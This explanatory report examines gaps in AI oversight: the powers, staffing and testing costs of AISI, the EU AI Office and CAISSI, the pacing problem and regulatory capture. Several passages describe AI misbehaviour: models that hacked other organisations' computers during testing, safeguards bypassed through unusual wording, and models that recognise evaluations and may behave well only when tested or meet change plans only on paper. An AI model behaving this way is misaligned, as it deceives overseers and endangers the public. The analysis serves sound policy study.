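# Institutional erosion and infrastructure gaps in the oversight of AI systems

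## What overseeing AI requires, and what counts as erosion or a gap

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it does, judging whether that is acceptable, and making someone act on the judgement. Governments, auditors, courts and AI companies share this work. Most debate about oversight concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build these models, and many other firms put them into chatbots, coding tools and agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

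The public bodies in this field are young. In November 2023 the British and American governments each founded an AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced models and usually has no power to regulate them. The European Union opened its AI Office, part of the European Commission, in May 2024. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The second American change followed the Trump administration's decision to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official use (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

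In the summer of 2026 the public learned that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' computers during testing. Such incidents raise the question of oversight capacity, meaning a body's ability to find out what happened, judge it and compel a response. People disagree about whether that capacity is growing, decaying or failing to form, partly because they measure different things.

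### Finding out, judging and compelling

Suppose a company, Northgate, has finished training a model called Heron and plans to release it in six weeks. Northgate's safety team finds that Heron normally refuses to explain how to make a certain toxin, but gives useful instructions when the user words the request in an unusual way. To find this before the release, an outside tester would need access to Heron, preferably with some of its safeguards switched off, computers to run it on, and staff who understand both toxins and language models. After the release there would be other ways to find out, such as incident reports, customer complaints and employee warnings.

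Before Northgate can act on the test result, someone has to decide how much help to a would-be poisoner is too much, given what that person could already find in a library, and whether Heron's benefits can offset the danger. This takes a threshold and a person with the authority to apply it. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that a government that answers to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. The committee also found that Britain had not yet defined its thresholds.

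If Northgate's managers share the safety team's worry, they will repair Heron or delay it. They may not, particularly if a competitor is about to release something similar. Oversight then depends on whether anyone can order a delay and penalize Northgate if it refuses.

A peer described a real case of this kind in the June 2026 House of Lords exchange *Artificial Intelligence*. According to the peer, AISI found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and Anthropic released them anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models. A company can release a model after such a warning because it has judged, perhaps correctly, that the remaining risk is small, so the case is better evidence that AISI could not have stopped the launch than that the launch was a mistake.

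### Who does the work

Seven kinds of body or group take part, and few of them can do all of it.

| Who | Main part in the work | What they could do about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Finding out, judging, compelling | Demand Northgate's records, examine Heron, restrict it, fine the company |
| AI safety institutes | Finding out, advising | Test Heron if Northgate grants access, and report its weaknesses |
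| Standards bodies | Judging | Publish a common method for measuring how much Heron helps a novice |
| Third-party auditors | Finding out, judging | Check Northgate's safety claims |
| Courts | Judging, compelling | Award damages after harm, or review a regulator's fine |
| Professions | Judging | Hold a doctor or engineer who relies on Heron to a code of conduct |
| Company safety teams | Finding out, advising managers | Test Heron first and press for a delay |

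A third-party audit is an examination by someone independent of both the company and the regulator. In practice, that independence is often limited. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objected that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on outside firms they choose. Standards are also at an early stage. NIST, the American standards agency, announced that its center CAISI is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

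Company safety teams see a model earlier and in more detail than anyone else, but their influence depends on their managers. The EU has tried to give these insiders a route to the regulator. When enforcement began, the AI Office launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

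### What the three main public bodies may do

The AI Office has by far the strongest legal position. Its powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 and come from four articles of the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may require a provider to supply its technical documentation and other information needed to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the AI Office suspects a risk of large-scale harm, *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate the model or have independent experts do so, with access that can include source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

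The Act calls all of these "requests", but *Article 101* makes them binding by allowing the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing documents or access as to breaking the substantive rules, so a provider cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding the evidence.

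The Commission set out the practical details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Evaluators may ask for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They may have the provider switch off logging of their activity. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must look at the expert's shared ownership and contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

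In Heron's case, the AI Office could demand the toxin test results, repeat the tests with full access and block the release in the EU. A fine would take longer because the Commission would first have to send Northgate its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union could then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

It is unclear how often the office will use these powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which explains what would change in August, the Commission called technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and kept the formal powers for cases where talks fall short. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 also have more time to comply, generally until August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

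AISI has none of these powers. It tests models because companies let it. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked what the British government could do to delay or prohibit a model that AISI considered a serious chemical, biological or nuclear weapons risk. Kanishka Narayan replied for the government in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI should be regulated at the point of use, and pointed to sector-specific laws. In April, Narayan described AISI's role as building an evidence base and working with companies on safeguards, and said it had tested more than 30 models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but considered it disconnected from regulatory action, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

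Voluntary access can also stop at short notice. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), by which time the Trump administration had withdrawn its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

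CAISSI's position is closer to AISI's than to the AI Office's because it has no power to compel. Its mandate, which NIST sets out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to reach voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. The mandate also requires CAISSI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual duty for a testing body. CAISSI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes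 voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the hacking tests the White House settled on in August 2026 are also voluntary.

Still, the 17 days without access suggest that a government can sometimes get what it wants from a company without a statute. News reports described the White House's message as a request, but AISI lost its early access. Legal powers are the most visible part of a government's ability to compel companies, and a company may have other reasons to please the government of the country where it is based.

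### Erosion, gaps and drift

Institutional erosion is the decline of an oversight function that a body once performed. AISI's loss of early access is a small, brief example. The institute had been testing new American models before release, but for 17 days it could not count on doing so.

An infrastructure gap is an oversight function that nobody yet has the means or authority to perform. For example, AISI cannot order Northgate to hold Heron back. This is a gap rather than erosion because AISI never had that power.

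Policy drift occurs when a rule loses its effect because circumstances change while the rule stays the same. For example, a law might require outside testing of any model that costs more than $100 million to train. If developers could build equally dangerous models for $20 million a few years later, the law would no longer cover many of the models it was meant for, even though no legislator had changed it. In policy dismantling, by contrast, a government deliberately cuts or weakens a rule or the body that enforces it.

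Showing a gap only requires evidence that a function is missing today. Showing erosion requires a record of what an institution used to do, and that record is short for those founded in 2023 and 2024. A gap can also make erosion possible. AISI's access could lapse so quickly because Parliament had never given it a legal right to test models.

### Coverage, and the trouble with measuring it

A body can lose ground without losing anything it has. Coverage expresses this as a ratio:

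coverage = oversight capacity ÷ what there is to oversee

A hypothetical testing body has 40 testers who each work 40 weeks a year, for a total of 1,600 tester-weeks. Developers release 20 models that year, and a proper examination of each takes 80 tester-weeks, so the workload is also 1,600 tester-weeks and coverage is 1. The next year the body's budget rises by half, which pays for 60 testers, or 2,400 tester-weeks. But developers release 30 models, and each now takes 120 tester-weeks to examine because the models can act on their own for days. The workload rises to 3,600 tester-weeks and coverage falls to 0.67. If competition for staff also raises the cost of a tester by a fifth, the budget pays for only 50 testers and coverage falls to 0.56.

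Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, made a claim of this kind about the real world in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Taylor argued that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not, and called the widening difference "verification asymmetry". Testing the claim would require measuring how much AI there is to check, which is the bottom of the ratio, and there is no agreed way to do that. An analyst could count models, companies, uses or incidents, and could reasonably give a frontier model far more weight than a minor one. Better tools also change the top of the ratio, which is how much overseers can check. For example, several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which can make each examination cheaper. Low coverage may be tolerable if overseers choose well what to examine, as financial auditors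 do when they check a sample of transactions.

Capacity is hard to measure too, and the usual indicators can move in opposite directions. Headcount doesn't show whether a body's staff can test a frontier model. A budget can grow more slowly than salaries and computing costs. Legal powers can change overnight without a change in staffing. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to fine companies, but not necessarily any new employees. In May, Christoph (2026) had warned in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office's unit for the riskiest models was small. A body can also lose access while its staff, budget and powers stay the same, as happened to AISI.

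Published output is probably the least reliable of these indicators. Narayan declined, in another answer of January 2026, to give a "running commentary" on the models being tested when asked which companies had given AISI early access. A body that publishes little may therefore still be doing a good deal of testing. Even a body with no binding powers may publish many reports.

People who think AI oversight is falling short give different explanations. Some say overseers lack the money, skill and speed to keep up with the companies. Others say the companies steer regulation towards their own interests, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Some critics think governments could oversee AI properly but choose to weaken oversight instead. Others argue that essential parts of the system were never built, so even willing and well-funded bodies would fall short. Researchers who study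 organisations point to people within companies and professions, who can grow used to breaking their own safety rules or lose the skills they need to check a machine. Still others reject the premise that oversight is falling short, either because they see it growing or because they think it should stay light.

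## The view that overseers lack the money, skill and speed to keep up

Many people who work on AI policy believe that overseers want to do the job properly but can't, and they give two different explanations. The resource argument is that public bodies can't afford the people and computing power that good oversight takes. The speed argument is that AI changes faster than any public body can learn about it and write rules for it, however much money the body has.

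### Pay and hiring

People who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities can often get jobs building one, so governments compete with AI companies for them, and the companies offer far more. In autumn 2025 the EU's AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at the top companies could easily earn over $1 million. EU staff pay very little tax, but that makes up only a small part of the difference. András Baneth, a consultant familiar with EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the EU little room to offer a sought-after candidate more.

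Hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission employs only EU citizens, and Baneth described an unwritten political wish for a mix of nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that there are very few European AI experts and that many move to the United States for higher pay. At the time, the AI Office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for that post had closed the previous December.

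The shortage continued after that autumn. By July 2026, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Five members of the European Parliament had by then warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units. Eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

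AISI grew much faster. The British government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like "great startups within government", as its chair Ian Hogarth told Transformer. It could pay more than a typical civil service job and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. It began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget.

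AISI's record is good evidence that a government can attract such people. It is weaker evidence of how to do so, because AISI had more money, looser rules and a wider pool of candidates all at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. AISI's researchers can also spend their time studying advanced models, while much of the AI Office's work is legal enforcement, which may appeal to fewer researchers.

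Transformer found that at least two AI Office employees had moved to AISI that year, rather than to the companies the office regulates. Those companies seem to hurt the office's staffing more by hiring people whom the EU might otherwise have recruited than by poaching its employees.

Public bodies that only buy or supervise AI have similar trouble. *THE COST OF STAYING AHEAD* (City Zero, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2026 that agencies struggled to recruit specialists who could judge contractors' AI proposals. A Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 130 central banks and financial regulators, along with financial firms and AI vendors, found that the firms were adopting AI at more than twice the regulators' rate. Only 24% of the regulators collected information on how the industry used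 AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026). The last two figures fit the resource argument less well, because sending banks a questionnaire is cheap compared with testing a frontier model. Some of these regulators may have had other priorities.

### What a thorough test costs

Computing power is the other large expense. An AI agent works by reading and writing tokens, which are short pieces of text, and testers normally limit how many it may use on a task. The limit saves money but can make a model look weaker than it is.

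AISI measured the effect on hacking tasks in a July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*. It estimated that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they could do so on tasks that would take 14 hours.

The difference arises because longer tasks take more tokens, so a low limit stops the agent partway through the longest and hardest ones. The tester then records a failure when more tokens might have led to success. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a tester who keeps the same limit will miss more of their ability each year. AISI found that the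 trend in hacking ability over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

An overseer with little money may therefore conclude that a dangerous model is safe, rather than just get a less precise picture of it. If Northgate's regulator could afford only short tests of Heron's hacking skills, it might approve the release because Heron failed tasks that it would have completed with a higher token limit.

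The effect is not universal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five sets of tasks outside hacking. They ran five attempts per task in which they told the model whether each answer was right, and five in which they did not. They then compared scores at the limits testers usually set with scores at much higher limits.

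| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

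The software tests gained little, probably because their usual token limits were already high. HealthBench gained almost nothing, even though its usual limit was very low. The gains on the first two tests varied widely, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. If so, cheap tests with low token limits are most misleading for hacking, one of the abilities that governments worry about most.

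A national institute can easily afford to test a model properly on short tasks. AISI's set of short hacking tasks has 71 items, and its researchers give each model five attempts at each. At 50 million tokens per attempt, that comes to at most 17.75 billion tokens. At $2 per million tokens, a price chosen only for illustration, the bill would be $35,500, compared with about $1,800 at the lower token limit. But AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, and that a week's work can take billions. With 71 tasks of that length and 2 billion tokens per attempt, testing one model's hacking skills would cost about $1.4 million at the same price and number of attempts.

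These costs are still small for a rich government, though not for a small regulator or an independent auditor. Prices per token tend to fall, and AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper runs. AISI has also released a free tool, optstop, that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

Expertise may be harder to buy than tokens, because someone has to keep inventing new tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in ...", meaning that models soon get nearly everything right. A test that every model passes can't show which is more dangerous. The cost of testing therefore includes hiring and paying experts.

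### Procedure as well as money

Some people who think the state lacks capacity don't put most of the blame on money. Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, argued in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) that American agencies have accumulated so many procedures that they often can't use the money and legal powers they have.

The "cascade" in Pahlka's title begins when legislators write a sensible rule that leaves room for judgement. Each level of the hierarchy then turns the rule into more specific instructions for the level below. The officials who approve the final work usually lack the technical knowledge to tell a good choice from a bad one, but they know they will be blamed if something goes wrong. Their safest course is to insist on everything the rule could mean.

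Pahlka's example is an American law on information security that gives software teams about 300 protective measures to choose from. A competent team should pick the measures that suit its system, but managers routinely make teams carry out all 300 before a launch. This can take months or years and leaves less time for testing, so the law ends up making government software less secure.

Hiring can go wrong in the same way. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a contest to find security flaws in Pentagon software, and the team that ran the contest encouraged Cable to apply for a job. A personnel officer rejected the application at the first stage because the programming tools on Cable's résumé did not seem to match the wording of the job description. When the team intervened, Cable was told to sell computers at an electronics store for a few years and apply again. Senior officials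 had to step in repeatedly before the Pentagon hired Cable. A higher salary would not have helped, because Cable already wanted the job.

Pahlka was writing about the government's own use of AI, so her argument applies only in part to the oversight of AI companies. The hiring problem applies well, since the AI Office and CAISI need people like Cable. She also argued that high private salaries are only part of the problem, because most agencies need people who can use existing models, and many people can do that. That reasoning doesn't fit an office that has to find hidden dangers in a frontier model. Such an office needs much rarer skills, so pay should matter more there.

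Pahlka's remedy is to ask an agency what is stopping it from doing its job, remove that obstacle, and then hold the agency accountable for its results. AISI's early history resembles this advice, and AISI's fast growth is some evidence for it. The trade-off is that an overseer that can hire whomever it likes, at any salary, is also easier to fill with people who are loyal to a minister or friendly to a company. Reformers introduced American civil service rules in the nineteenth century to stop politicians from giving jobs to their friends.

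Broughel (2026), an economist who studies regulation, raised a broader objection in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, which discusses whether AI would improve government agencies. He argued that an agency with more capacity but the same incentives may produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. This seems to apply to AI oversight too. If a regulator gains nothing from finding a problem and gets into trouble for delaying a popular product, extra staff may mostly produce longer reports. Good oversight probably requires more resources, but they would not be enough in that case.

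### The argument from speed

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, that could trouble even a rich and flexible regulator. Early in the life of a technology, nobody can predict its effects on society well enough to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that controlling it is difficult and expensive. Diallo (2026), in *The Pacing Problem Is Structural*, compared this dilemma with the "evidence dilemma" that a United Nations scientific panel on AI has described, in which policymakers may have to wait for evidence until it is too late to act on it.

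Overseers can quickly lose the chance to act on open-weight models. A company can add safeguards to a model it keeps on its own computers, or withdraw it, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. The AI Office could order the company to recall the model, but the copies would remain. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A government that first sees a dangerous skill in a closed model may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar skill.

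The related pacing problem is that law moves more slowly than technology. Unlike the Collingridge dilemma, which is about knowledge, it would remain even if everyone knew exactly what a technology did. Passing a law takes drafting, consultation and votes, and writing the detailed rules takes longer still. Pahlka cited a GAO estimate that an American agency takes four years on average to make a rule with public comment. Diallo pointed out that much of this slowness is deliberate. It gives people time to object and makes it harder for a government to impose a bad rule in haste.

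AISI previously estimated, using its lower token limit, that the length of hacking task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double about ten times in four years, growing about 1,000-fold. If the trend lasted that long, an agency that began a four-year rulemaking when models could do a two-hour task would finish when they could do more than a year of full-time human work. AISI has followed the trend only since late 2024 and only for one kind of task, so this rough calculation is not a forecast. But the agency would have a problem even if progress were far slower.

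The EU's experience fits this pattern. The Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. Legislators adopted the Act in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The EU appointed the Act's scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026, according to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI* of a New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Voss, who had asked for more staff, also came to think that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-changing subject.

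The Act's history is also some evidence against a strict version of the pacing problem. General-purpose models came into wide use while legislators were still negotiating, and the legislators, though slow, added rules for them before the Act passed.

American bills are weaker evidence that overseers are too slow. In April 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill to require safety tests of AI models. Five months later it had made no progress, and the chairman of the relevant House committee did not expect a vote on AI legislation until 2027, according to Parekh. But legislatures can act within days when a majority is determined to, so a stalled bill may reflect disagreement more than slowness.

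### When disclosure stops helping

If AI keeps improving faster than its overseers do, the overseers may eventually fail to understand what they are looking at, even with plenty of time and complete access. Tony Rost, who runs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, examined this possibility in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026). He compared six arrangements for overseeing AI, including one borrowed from nuclear inspection.

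Rost rated each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions from political theory. Legitimacy requires public reasons that the people bound by a decision could accept. Accountability requires the overseen party to reveal what it does, explain it and face consequences. An arrangement has corrigibility if someone outside can correct or stop the system, and non-domination if the people affected can effectively challenge decisions. Subsidiarity means making decisions at the lowest level that can handle them. Resilience is the ability to keep working when one part fails.

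| Arrangement | Dimensions strained or failing (of 6) | Why overseers can't see clearly | Would disclosure solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | 3 | Trade secrets | Yes |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | 1 | Too many devices to review closely | Partly |
| EU AI Act | 3 | Standards bodies turn ideas such as fairness into technical rules | Partly |
| Nuclear inspection, as a model for AI | 2 | Inspectors can count centrifuges but not AI abilities | No |
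| AISI | 4 | Models notice tests and change their behaviour | No |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 | Companies set, run and interpret their own tests | No |

Courts could solve the problem of sentencing software by forcing the vendor to reveal how it works. The best-known program, COMPAS, is a statistical model that predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers, and a trained reviewer could assess it easily. Frontier models are different because they can react to being examined. Rost cited research in which models recognised evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. If Heron refused to help with poisons whenever it detected a test, an outside expert might be unable to tell what it would do for an ordinary customer, even after Northgate handed over all of the model's weights and training records.

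Rost argues that disclosure fails when the overseen party can adapt to it, or when the same company controls both the information and its interpretation. People sometimes summarise this argument more broadly, as the claim that disclosure fails once the overseen party is far more capable than the overseer. But Rost expects that a very capable system that doesn't react to oversight, such as a model that predicts protein shapes, would remain open to inspection.

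The ratings are weak evidence for the speed argument. One person made all 36. The arrangements that deal with the most capable models are also the newest and have the least legal power, so their poor scores may have nothing to do with capability. Rost acknowledged that the sample can't separate the two explanations. Without the voluntary commitments and the nuclear analogy, the number of strained or failing dimensions is 3, 1, 3 and 4 as capability rises, which shows no clear trend. The evidence that models recognise tests is much stronger and doesn't depend on the ratings.

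Rost also found that some kinds of control depend less on understanding than others. A regulator can order a company to switch off a system without knowing how it works. Legitimacy is harder to maintain because it requires reasons people can follow. An overseer that has fallen far behind the technology might therefore still be able to shut a system down, but no longer be able to explain when and why it should.

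### What money could and could not fix

Suppose the EU tripled the AI Office's budget. If the resource argument is right, the office should work much better within a year or two. It could run long tests of every major model and, if the EU also relaxed its hiring rules, fill its empty posts. The speed argument implies that the office would still be applying a law designed for earlier models and testing models that may detect that they are being tested.

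AISI is close to a real trial of this view, because it had generous funding and few bureaucratic constraints from the start. Its tests still understated what models could do, but its own researchers noticed the problem, published early results in March 2026 and a fuller account in July, and now test models at several token limits. This gives the resource argument some support, since a well-funded public body corrected a serious error within months. However, funding has not given AISI the power to make rules or a reliable way to test a model that knows it is being tested.

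The two arguments partly overlap. With more money, an agency can hire more lawyers to write rules faster, and it can pay for research into models that behave differently when tested. Governments can also change their procedures, and *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) called for a new approach of this kind. Money helps least with the Collingridge dilemma, because it cannot provide evidence about effects that have not happened yet.

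### Regulators that have kept up

Some regulators seem to manage fast-changing technology quite well, which is an obvious problem for the speed argument. By early 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Rost gave the agency the best ratings in the comparison, including strong ones for accountability and corrigibility. It can order recalls and withdraw permission to sell a device. It can also charge manufacturers fees, which helps with the shortage of money.

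The FDA has also found a way around part of the pacing problem. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a significant change to a device, which would be impractical for software that improves every few months. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer and the FDA agree in advance which changes are acceptable and how the manufacturer will check them. Only changes outside the plan need a new review, so the FDA doesn't have to assess every new version.

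Defenders of the speed argument can reply that these devices are easy cases. About three quarters of them are for radiology, and most do one narrow task with a fixed algorithm that reviewers can understand. When Rost was writing, the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI. Rost also suggested that a system able to detect the limits agreed in a change plan might satisfy them on paper and still behave in ways nobody intended.

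This reply works against the claim that the FDA shows how to oversee frontier models, but the change plans still seem to disprove the general claim that law always falls behind technology. The FDA also succeeds partly because a manufacturer generally can't sell a new kind of device until the FDA has authorised it, so a slow review delays the sale. AISI has no such power, and the AI Office can keep a model off the market only in limited circumstances.

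Governments could give AI regulators the same control over timing, but this would delay useful products along with dangerous ones. Their work would also be much harder than reviewing medical devices. An FDA reviewer can ask whether a program detects tumours in a scan, but a reviewer of a general-purpose model would have to consider thousands of possible uses, many of which nobody had thought of yet.

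## The view that AI companies shape the bodies that oversee them

An overseer with plenty of money and time can still fail if the companies it oversees influence what it looks for and what it decides. Scholars call this regulatory capture and have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in older industries such as railways, airlines and broadcasting. Many people now suspect it in AI, though proof is much harder to find.

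### Old commissions and purchased rules

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while doing very little, and predicted that as it grew older it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". According to Carpenter and Moss (2014) in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the letter became core evidence for the first scholars of regulatory capture.

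The political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle of regulatory commissions in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). In the first stage, gestation, people campaign for a law, often for decades, because they feel harmed by an industry. In its youth, the new commission is energetic, but its inexperienced staff face experienced industry lawyers. Meanwhile, the campaigners think they have won and turn to other causes. In maturity, the commission hears mainly from the industry, prefers routine to conflict and starts to see the industry's health as part of its job. By the last stage, old age, it mostly protects existing companies.

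The economist George Stigler thought capture could begin much earlier. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry generally acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both in return for subsidies or rules that keep competitors out.

The industry outspends the public on influencing regulation because the public's losses are spread across so many people. Suppose a rule lets ten companies overcharge 40 million customers by $5 each per year, and the companies split the $200 million equally. Each company would spend a few million dollars to keep its $20 million, but few customers would spend an afternoon fighting over $5. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of this kind of regulatory capture as one argument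 against a central AI regulator, but notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors.

In later theories, officials can serve an industry without wanting anything from it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than regulators can properly assess. James Kwak, another legal scholar, described cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, know them socially or admire them. Such an official may sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the public.

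These theories differ on when capture is likely to occur. The AI Office and the AI safety institutes are only a few years old, so Bernstein's life cycle would put them in their youth, and the worst capture would come later. If Stigler was right, companies could have influenced them from the start, especially while legislators were drafting laws such as the EU AI Act. Cultural capture could begin even before a regulator exists.

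### How influence reaches an overseer

Lobbying begins with access. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), one expert told Wei, Ezell and colleagues that American politicians "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations then present similar arguments as the view of the whole industry, although the largest members may have the most control over these associations. Officials who hear one position from many people, and little from the other side, may come to see it as the consensus.

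Industry lobbies on AI much more than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite figures from the campaign group Public Citizen showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. In the same year, industry took part in 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission. These figures measure effort and access, not whether companies got what they wanted.

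Companies can also gain influence when people move between industry and government. An official who hopes to work for an AI company may hesitate to offend it, and a former official knows whom to call and how a rule was written. Cédric O, formerly a senior French official and a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from requirements in the EU AI Act. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, who led the US Senate, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

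Movement in the opposite direction, from companies to government, is harder to judge. AISI is useful in large part because of what its recruits from Google DeepMind and OpenAI know, but they may also have brought some of their former employers' assumptions. A government that refused to hire such people would avoid this risk but might be unable to test frontier models at all.

Companies also have a subtler kind of influence because they control technical information. A developer knows how it trained a model, what went wrong and which tests it ran, and it can usually choose how much of this to publish. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies can also publicise cases in which AI did a lot of good, which makes regulation seem less urgent. Officials who recognise their ignorance turn to the dominant companies for expertise, and *Law Proofing the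 Future* (2026) points out that these companies are "not disinterested". Aviation regulators depend on manufacturers in a similar way, because the manufacturers' engineers do part of the checking for aircraft certification.

Agenda-setting happens earlier, when people decide which problems and solutions to discuss. If lawmakers accept that the United States is in an AI race with China, they will probably ask how to regulate without slowing AI development, and may never consider whether to slow it. Companies can publish their own safety policies before any law exists, so that legislators treat the policies as a starting point. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight over technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows far better than its critics.

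Governments sometimes invite companies to help set the agenda. In May 2026 the Trump administration was discussing a working group in which technology executives and officials would examine possible oversight procedures, according to a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The group could give officials knowledge they badly need, but before anyone else had seen a proposal, the executives would have a say in how the government checks their products.

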